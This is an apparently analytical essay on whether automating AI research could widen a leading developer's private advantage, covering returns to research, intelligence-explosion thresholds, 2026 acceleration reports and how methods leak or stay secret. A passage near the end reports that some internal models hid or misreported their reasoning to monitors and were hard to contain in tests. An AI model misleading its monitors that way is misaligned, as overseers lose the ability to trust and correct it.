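Automation could also make copying faster, since an agent that can develop a new method can probably reproduce one from a rough description. If copying becomes three times as fast, the six-month lag falls to two months and the leader's advantage returns to 27^(1/6), or about 1.7x. But if a rival spends half of the lag on a training run that agents can't shorten, the lag falls only to four months and the advantage is 3x. So the gap widens only if automation speeds up the leader's discoveries more than it speeds up copying.

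Automated research also makes chips more important, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on them. Under Greenblatt's equation, a developer with a tenth of its rival's research compute already moves at 35% of the rival's speed. If AI does all the work at both companies, the smaller developer also has a tenth of the labour, and its speed falls to 10%. More efficient inference could give it more labour, but to keep up it would have to run its AI researchers about 66 times as efficiently as the rival. With two thirds of the rival's compute, it would need to be only about twice as efficient. Automation could therefore help a developer that has a small share of the world's chips but direct rivals of about the same size, and would probably hurt one with far fewer chips than its rivals.

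A lead that comes from fast progress also shrinks when progress slows. If the leader's rate falls from 27x a year back to 3x, with rivals still copying six months behind, the private advantage drops from 5.2x to 3x in three months and to 1.7x in six. If progress stops altogether, rivals have all the leader's algorithmic improvements after six months, and the developer with the most chips is ahead again. To stay ahead, the leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into something more lasting, such as by earning the money to buy chips.

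### Would research keep getting faster?

A one-time speed-up gives a one-time increase in the gap. The gap could grow much more in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, who find the next improvement sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more research than the last.

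The returns to research, r, measure which of these effects is stronger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

In a closely related definition from Epoch AI, doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. The threshold of 1 follows from this in a few steps. Suppose AI does all the research and the chips are fixed, so that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. To double efficiency again, they have to multiply cumulative research effort by 2^(1/r), but they now work at twice the rate. Each doubling therefore takes

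2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is steady. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long, and the process fizzles out.

The table uses the same model to show what happens to a private advantage when the leader's first doubling after full automation takes six months and rivals copy everything with a six-month lag.

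| Months after full automation | Advantage if r = 0.5 | Advantage if r = 1 | Advantage if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 12 | 1.5x | 2x | 2.9x |
| 18 | 1.3x | 2x | 11.7x |

A fixed lag gives the leader a growing advantage above the threshold. Below it, the advantage shrinks even though automated research is faster than human research was. The r = 2 column can't continue for long, because efficiency in this model becomes infinite before the end of the 21st month.

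Published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Informal guesses have run from about 0.5 to 6. Much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about the rate of software progress. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the usual estimates of r relied on too low a figure, 3x a year. As an illustration, if research input had been tripling every year, software progress of 3x a year would give an r of 1, measured on a log scale, and Anson Ho's preferred 10x would give 2.1. His 80% interval of 2x to 50x would give an r between 0.6 and 3.6.

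*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a disagreement over how much faster AI progress would be if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, all worked on AI. Some experts expect several years of progress in a single year, while others expect something to block the feedback loop of AIs improving AI. The essay argues that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question.

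### Does growing compute inflate r?

Scale-dependent methods could make r look too high, because part of their measured gain comes from growth in training compute rather than research. A software intelligence explosion would involve few extra chips, so past gains would be a poor guide to future ones.

Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the error is small, given how companies probably measure their progress. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The natural way to measure the year's gain is to ask how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the gain is

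10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

which Davidson rounds to 3x. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5x. Davidson invented these numbers, but they illustrate why the bias may be modest. The company compares each year's methods with the previous year's, and compute hasn't grown much in between. If it measures every few months, the bias is smaller still.

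Forethought has published a calculation with a much larger correction, based on the study by Gundlach and colleagues. The study estimates that efficiency rose 21,400x from 2017 to 2025 with the historical growth in compute, but only 155x with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency grows about 3.3x a year in the first case, doubling about every 7 months, and about 1.9x a year in the second, doubling about every 13 months. The correction is larger mainly because the comparison keeps a pre-Transformer design as its baseline while compute grows for eight years, whereas Davidson's company updates its baseline every year.

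Davidson's method is better suited to measurements made inside a company. He offers it as a guess about where rumours that efficiency improves 10x a year come from, and no company has published the data needed to check it. The method gives less support to estimates of r based on public studies covering a decade or more, because those studies may contain the larger bias.

Even a modest bias can change the outcome if r is close to 1. Going from 3.3x to 2.5x reduces the growth rate by 24% on a log scale. That would lower an r of 2 to 1.5, still well above 1, but would push an r of 1.2 below 1, to 0.9. Real methods could also depend on scale more strongly than in Davidson's example. If a whole year's gains behaved like the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the corrected figure would be about 2.2x.

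Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought describes pools of methods that become available as training runs get larger. If an explosion began when developers were training with 10^32 FLOP, automated researchers might find many methods that don't work at 10^27 FLOP, and the past rate of discovery wouldn't show how many.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

The main opposing argument is that a million automated researchers could propose ideas and write code almost without limit, but the chips could run only so many of their tests at once. If Josephson is right that the largest advances take a lot of compute to validate, an explosion driven by software alone is less likely. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

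By Greenblatt's equation, if experiment compute is fixed, ten times as much research labour would make progress roughly 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it roughly 13 times as fast. Tripling the pace would take about 7.4 times the labour. Fixed compute also raises the threshold for an explosion. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency but their experiments don't, total research input grows only as efficiency to the power 0.55, so each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. These estimates are too pessimistic if better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need, and too optimistic if some discoveries require a minimum amount of compute.

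Experiments limit some kinds of research labour more than others. Once the chips are always busy, a faster programmer adds little, but a researcher who chooses better experiments still helps. How far automated research could widen the gap therefore depends heavily on whether AI learns to judge well what to test, as well as to write the tests.

Ho adds that existing models leave out the growth of training runs as a source of software progress, and so overstate the contribution of research effort. He sees ways that progress could continue without larger runs. AI researchers might find methods with large benefits at today's scale, or build better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which may depend less on the size of the run. AI models also improved in the year before his February 2026 review without much growth in training compute. The review left him thinking an explosion is less likely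 than he had thought, but still possible. He gives "something like a 15% chance" to five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. At that rate, a six-month lead would give a developer an efficiency advantage of more than 300x. With an eighth of the world's chips, that developer would have about 98% of the world's effective compute.

Eth and Davidson treat training time as a separate possible bottleneck. If every new generation of AI researchers needs a training run of several months, each cycle of the feedback loop takes at least that long. A developer could shorten the runs by making them smaller, or improve existing models with further training, but either approach might reduce the gain.

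### How far efficiency can rise

There must be some minimum amount of compute for any given ability, though nobody knows how close current methods are to it. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. One estimate, based on the Chinchilla scaling law, is that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Tillman doubts this estimate. Under the law, a small model can make up for its size with more data, but researchers fitted the law to models with fairly ordinary ratios of data to size, and nobody has tested it anywhere near that extreme.

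Data might be the limit instead. AI that improves itself inside a data centre could become excellent at laboratory tasks but remain poor at work that requires experience of the outside world. Davidson thinks neither this nor a general shortage of data would stop an intelligence explosion.

A limit on efficiency also limits the advantage a developer can gain from secret methods. Suppose the best possible methods are 1,000 times as efficient as today's. A leader improving 3x a year would reach that limit in a little over six years, while one improving 27x a year would reach it in about two. If rivals stay six months behind, the faster pace gives the leader a larger advantage for a shorter time. In both cases, everyone ends up at the same efficiency.

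### What developers reported in 2026

The speed-ups in these models are assumptions. Developers have begun to publish evidence about actual speed-ups, but most of it doesn't measure efficiency.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each for every human workday. The median researcher was using agents worth more than $600 a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

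These figures measure how much OpenAI uses agents, and nothing in the report suggests that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's. If it were, OpenAI would have about four times the research labour it had before, and by Greenblatt's equation progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025. The company cautions that research progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers.

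*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November update in which OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems. That failure rate matters especially for a private advantage, because inference engineering is one of the main ways to get more out of the same chips.

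METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the time horizons of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and it reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimization.

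Models did worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness is serious if choosing good experiments is the kind of labour that a shortage of chips makes most valuable. METR tested models that anyone can buy, so their abilities give no developer a private advantage.

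Google DeepMind measured its own progress more directly, with an internal index of model capability. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of its production code, but the index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. On 29 November, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said a major factor in its recent gains was recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors. The two statements may cover different periods, or AI may have contributed a great deal to progress that was no faster than usual. The interview included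 no measurement that could show which explanation is right.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

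The figure was only 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is less than half. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute would then account for some of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, a developer that can't afford more experiments would get a much smaller speed-up from the same agents.

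The index combines benchmark scores, so it reflects larger training runs as well as better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much comes from methods. If the pace of overall progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, compute multipliers have to grow more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration. Since new methods also require experiments, AI would have to speed up the researchers' own work by even more, perhaps tenfold by now. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

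From a starting rate of 3x a year, Cotra's range implies efficiency gains of 9x to 27x a year, and a six-month lag would mean a 3x to 5.2x difference in efficiency. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, as METR found across all developers, the same reasoning gives about 2.4x to 2.7x. These figures are converted from a benchmark trend, and no outsider has measured the efficiency gains behind it. They also compare Anthropic with its own past. If OpenAI and Google have sped up their own research as much, Anthropic's advantage over them may not have grown at all.

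Progress could speed up further. METR saw no bottleneck or steep decline in returns that would prevent this, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

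## Could automated research keep methods secret for longer?

Anthropic had reason to redact METR's report, since anyone who sees a method can pass it on. Automated research might reduce that risk, because an AI system that finds a better way to train models can't take it to a rival the way a departing employee can. It might also make methods easier to steal or rediscover. There is evidence about how methods reach rivals now, but no developer has yet run a fully automated research programme, so the effect of automation on each route is mostly conjecture.

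### Publication

The large American developers had mostly stopped publishing their methods before automation could make any difference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher from that report who could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer papers now. Some papers are never published, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

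John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, and his colleagues searched for papers led by researchers at 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half of the companies had never led one, as ScienceNet's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026) reports. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study somewhat overstates the companies' secrecy because it didn't count blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now describe much of their work. But companies have a clear incentive to keep methods secret, since Google patented parts of the Transformer and nobody paid for them.

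Automation probably reduces what leading companies publish a little further. Human researchers want to publish for their careers, and a company that depends on fewer researchers has less reason to let them. A leader still can't stop others from publishing the same idea, as Z.ai did with its work on recurrent depth. Such publications may become rarer too, since Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models to themselves.

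### People who leave and people who talk

California law voids nearly all agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there, so a researcher can usually leave one laboratory and start at another straight away, but may not take trade secrets. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has economic value for that reason, and its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret.

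A recent case suggests how hard it is to enforce trade secret protections against a rival. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over former xAI employees, including an engineer named Xuechen Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already revised its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that Lin did not let it do so again. She found no plausible claim that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The ruling doesn't establish that nothing leaked, but it does mean that a company has to plead something specific about what happened inside its competitor, even though it can't see inside.

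Much of the leakage probably happens without anyone changing jobs. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 specialists in AI and security and catalogued 44 ways methods could leak. The specialists worried most about people, including employees who say too much in casual conversation or at a conference. They noted that an idea as valuable as the Transformer's attention mechanism is small enough to leak at a party. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for the company Gladstone AI and, in *America's Superintelligence Project*, called Silicon Valley gossip "a surprisingly reliable source of information" about what leading developers would do next. These findings don't show how many methods leak in a usable form.

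The best argument that automation could prolong secrecy is that AI workers would be easier to control than human researchers. The 2025 essay *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* describes a scenario in which a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. Those workers can't leave the building, and the company can monitor everything they write and erase their memories when they finish. It could also use AI to watch its remaining employees' computers for leaks. The essay presents this as a danger, because the public might not learn that a company was building superintelligence, and calls such a project "somewhat unlikely, but plausible". Keeping a method secret is easier than keeping a whole project secret, since the company can announce its results without explaining how it got them.

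A long series of small improvements would also help keep methods secret. Forty independent gains of 5% multiply to about 7x, though real gains overlap, so it would take more than forty. A researcher who left with five of them would give a rival 1.28x and reduce the leader's advantage to 5.5x, whereas a single sevenfold idea could leak in one conversation. Some of the small gains would also be useless elsewhere. According to *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), OpenAI's models have been writing software for Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed, and their code for selected parts of a model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. A competitor without the chip can't do much with that code, but it might have an AI that writes equally good code for its own chips.

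Little of this has happened so far. OpenAI's agents work alongside thousands of employees and haven't replaced them. If a company did shrink its research staff, it would temporarily have more former employees who knew its methods and had reason to work for a rival. Each remaining researcher would also know more, making them a better target for recruiters and spies.

Companies protect methods by giving each group only the information it needs. According to the 2025 essay, AI should make this easier, because an assistant could release information to an employee only when a task required it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to most of a company's code may instead reveal one team's secrets to another. The outcome depends on how carefully a company sets its permissions. In a race, companies will be tempted to give agents broad access because it makes the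 agents more useful.

### Keeping models inside the company

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a method observable if outsiders can detect it from a product. For example, a model's speed and outputs can give clues about its architecture. Methods that save compute in training are hard to observe even when the model is released, so withholding the model adds the least protection for them. It adds more for a conspicuous new method, such as the one behind the first reasoning models.

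Developers already use their models for some time before selling them, though they rarely give dates. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders couldn't use it, and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's remark about product plans, made in the week of a launch, so it's weak evidence about research. But within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which agents had found using a next-generation model "significantly more capable" than Astra. Liberty observes that the leader may already be working with the next generation by the time competitors can buy the current one.

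Anthropic first offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, in April 2026, and one of its mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that people at both companies have debated whether to keep their best future models for internal use only, for safety reasons. More than two dozen sources described models that were hard to contain or control in tests. Withholding models for safety would have the same effect on secrecy as hiding methods on purpose.

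The same reporting weakens the argument that AI workers keep secrets better than people do. Mills's sources said that some of the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. A company can't count on perfect monitoring of AI workers if they sometimes mislead the monitor. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

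Money also limits how long a company can keep its best models to itself. The 2025 essay's mid-range guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and it notes that private investors have paid for projects of around $50 billion. These figures are all rough. In the meantime, the company could keep selling weaker models or give a few industries limited access to the strong ones. The essay's critics add that investors want to see growth and that nobody can hide a data centre of that size. Outsiders who see the data centre can tell how much compute the developer has, but very little about how well the developer uses it.

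### Theft

The most alarming claims about theft come from anonymous insiders, who told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models. They also said that researchers at one laboratory joked that they were "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was spying on everything they did. Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, though they also say that most developers had improved their security somewhat since 2024. The public can't check their sources, and they argue for much heavier security around a possible national project.

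*AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the case of a former Google engineer whom a court found guilty of economic espionage and of stealing confidential AI technology. Detected thefts are a poor guide to the total, because undetected thefts never reach court.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, each designed for a stronger attacker than the last. The third should stop criminal gangs and most disloyal employees, but would noticeably inconvenience companies. The fourth is meant to withstand an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The fifth is meant to withstand an operation that is among a state's highest priorities, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so a stolen method that halved a bill of that size would save more in a year than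 even the most expensive of these attacks would cost.

At the fifth level, staff might live on site, with no remote work and strict limits on travel, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas. That last rule would be especially awkward for AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas. The specialists mostly agreed that strong protection would be burdensome, but disagreed about whether it was worth it. Suppose that strict security slows a leader's research by 10% but doubles the lag from six months to a year. At threefold progress a year, the private advantage would rise from 1.7x to 3^0.9, or about 2.7x. If the security really doubled the lag, this gain would far outweigh the loss from slower research.

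AI workers don't travel or go home, so most of these restrictions wouldn't hinder them. A developer with a mostly automated workforce could therefore reach the higher levels while losing much less productivity. It would still need a few people to direct the work, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a company could manage the top levels without government help. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls the whole field of securing algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped".

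However, automation also puts more of the secrets in one place. A human researcher knows only part of what the company knows, while a model that runs the research needs access to the company's code and experimental records. If the company also trains the model on them, some of the methods may end up in the model itself. Even an ordinary model's parameters can reveal some of the techniques used to build it. A thief who stole an automated researcher could also use it to find more methods, provided the thief had the chips to run it. This is particularly bad for a leader that depends on efficiency, because a rival with more chips would then have the efficient methods too.

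AI is also getting better at finding the weaknesses that attackers use, but defenders benefit too. Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A leader that keeps its best model private can use it to secure its software before attackers have anything comparable, though this does little about bribed employees.

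### Governments and auditors

Outside oversight gives more people inside knowledge of a company's work. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both said they would welcome independent evaluators inside their companies. The News International reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) that outside experts, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, replied with a list of conditions. Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first evaluator of this kind.

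Both companies then sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from evaluating two laboratories at once. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports from firms it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details but lets reviewers disclose large cuts.

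Some of this conflict is unavoidable. To find out whether a model's reasoning is still readable, an evaluator has to ask about its architecture, and Astra's architecture was the secret. If automation makes AI more dangerous, evaluators will need to see more of the research process, which adds pressure to disclose it.

However, a government could learn a method without rivals learning it. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models before release. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that by September the framework was still unpublished and more than two dozen organisations from the left and right were asking to see it. Early access to a finished model also needn't include the methods used to build it. Officials who saw those methods might well help guard them,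 in which case government involvement would make secrets last longer.

### Rivals with similar AI

A rival can legally obtain a method by discovering it independently, and automation probably strengthens this route more than any other. On 9 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Willison (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao on AI's effect on mathematics. Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project had time to develop. He worried that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions.

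If the same thing happens in AI research, leaks that used to be harmless become damaging. A rival that hears only that a competitor is reusing layers, or has changed its optimizer, could set thousands of agents to try every version of the idea. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because a computer can check a proof with little computation. Checking a training method takes experiments, and scale-dependent methods need large ones, so a rival with few spare chips would follow up far fewer rumours.

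Companies may also find the same methods because they use the same AI. Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. If two laboratories draw on the same published literature and ask similar models how to make training cheaper, they will probably get overlapping answers. The leader is protected by its internal model, which is better than the one its rivals can rent, and by the years of private experimental results it can learn from. No one knows how much either matters.

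Automated research might also weaken trade secret protection, which doesn't cover information that others can readily ascertain. A rival could argue that a method never qualified if any good AI can find it in a week.

### Adding the routes together

The balance between fewer human leaks and faster rediscovery can be put in a simple formula. Suppose that n people know a method, that each has a yearly chance p of passing it to rivals, and that rivals get it in other ways, mainly by rediscovery, at a rate of q times a year. On average the method stays private for

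1 / (n × p + q) years

Raising the leader's yearly rate of progress to this power gives its typical private advantage. The table uses invented numbers, with p at 0.2%.

| Case | Human leaks per year | Rediscoveries per year | Average time private | Leader's progress per year | Private advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people know each method | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8 months | 3x | 2.1x |
| 50 people know | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 months | 3x | 6.2x |
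| 50 people know, rivals rediscover three times as fast | 0.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 months | 3x | 2.0x |
| The same, and the leader's research is also three times as fast | 0.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 months | 27x | 7.8x |
| 500 people know, rediscovery and research both three times as fast | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.8 months | 27x | 3.7x |

In the third row, faster rediscovery cancels everything the leader gained from having fewer people know its methods. In the fourth, methods stay private for slightly less time than in the first, but the leader's faster research makes the advantage almost four times as large. Even if no human ever leaked anything, rediscovery would keep the advantage in the fourth row from exceeding 9x.

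On these numbers, auditors hardly affect how long a method stays secret. Adding 20 of them to the 50 people in the fourth row, each as likely to leak as an employee, would shorten the average from 7.5 months to 7.3. The companies' concern makes more sense if auditors see many methods at once or are more likely than employees to end up working for a rival.

The formula is least reliable for theft, because it assumes that methods leak one at a time. A spy who copied the model that runs the research, along with its records, could take all the methods in a day. A leader might therefore keep its full advantage for two years, then lose almost all of it overnight and not find out until a rival's models improved.
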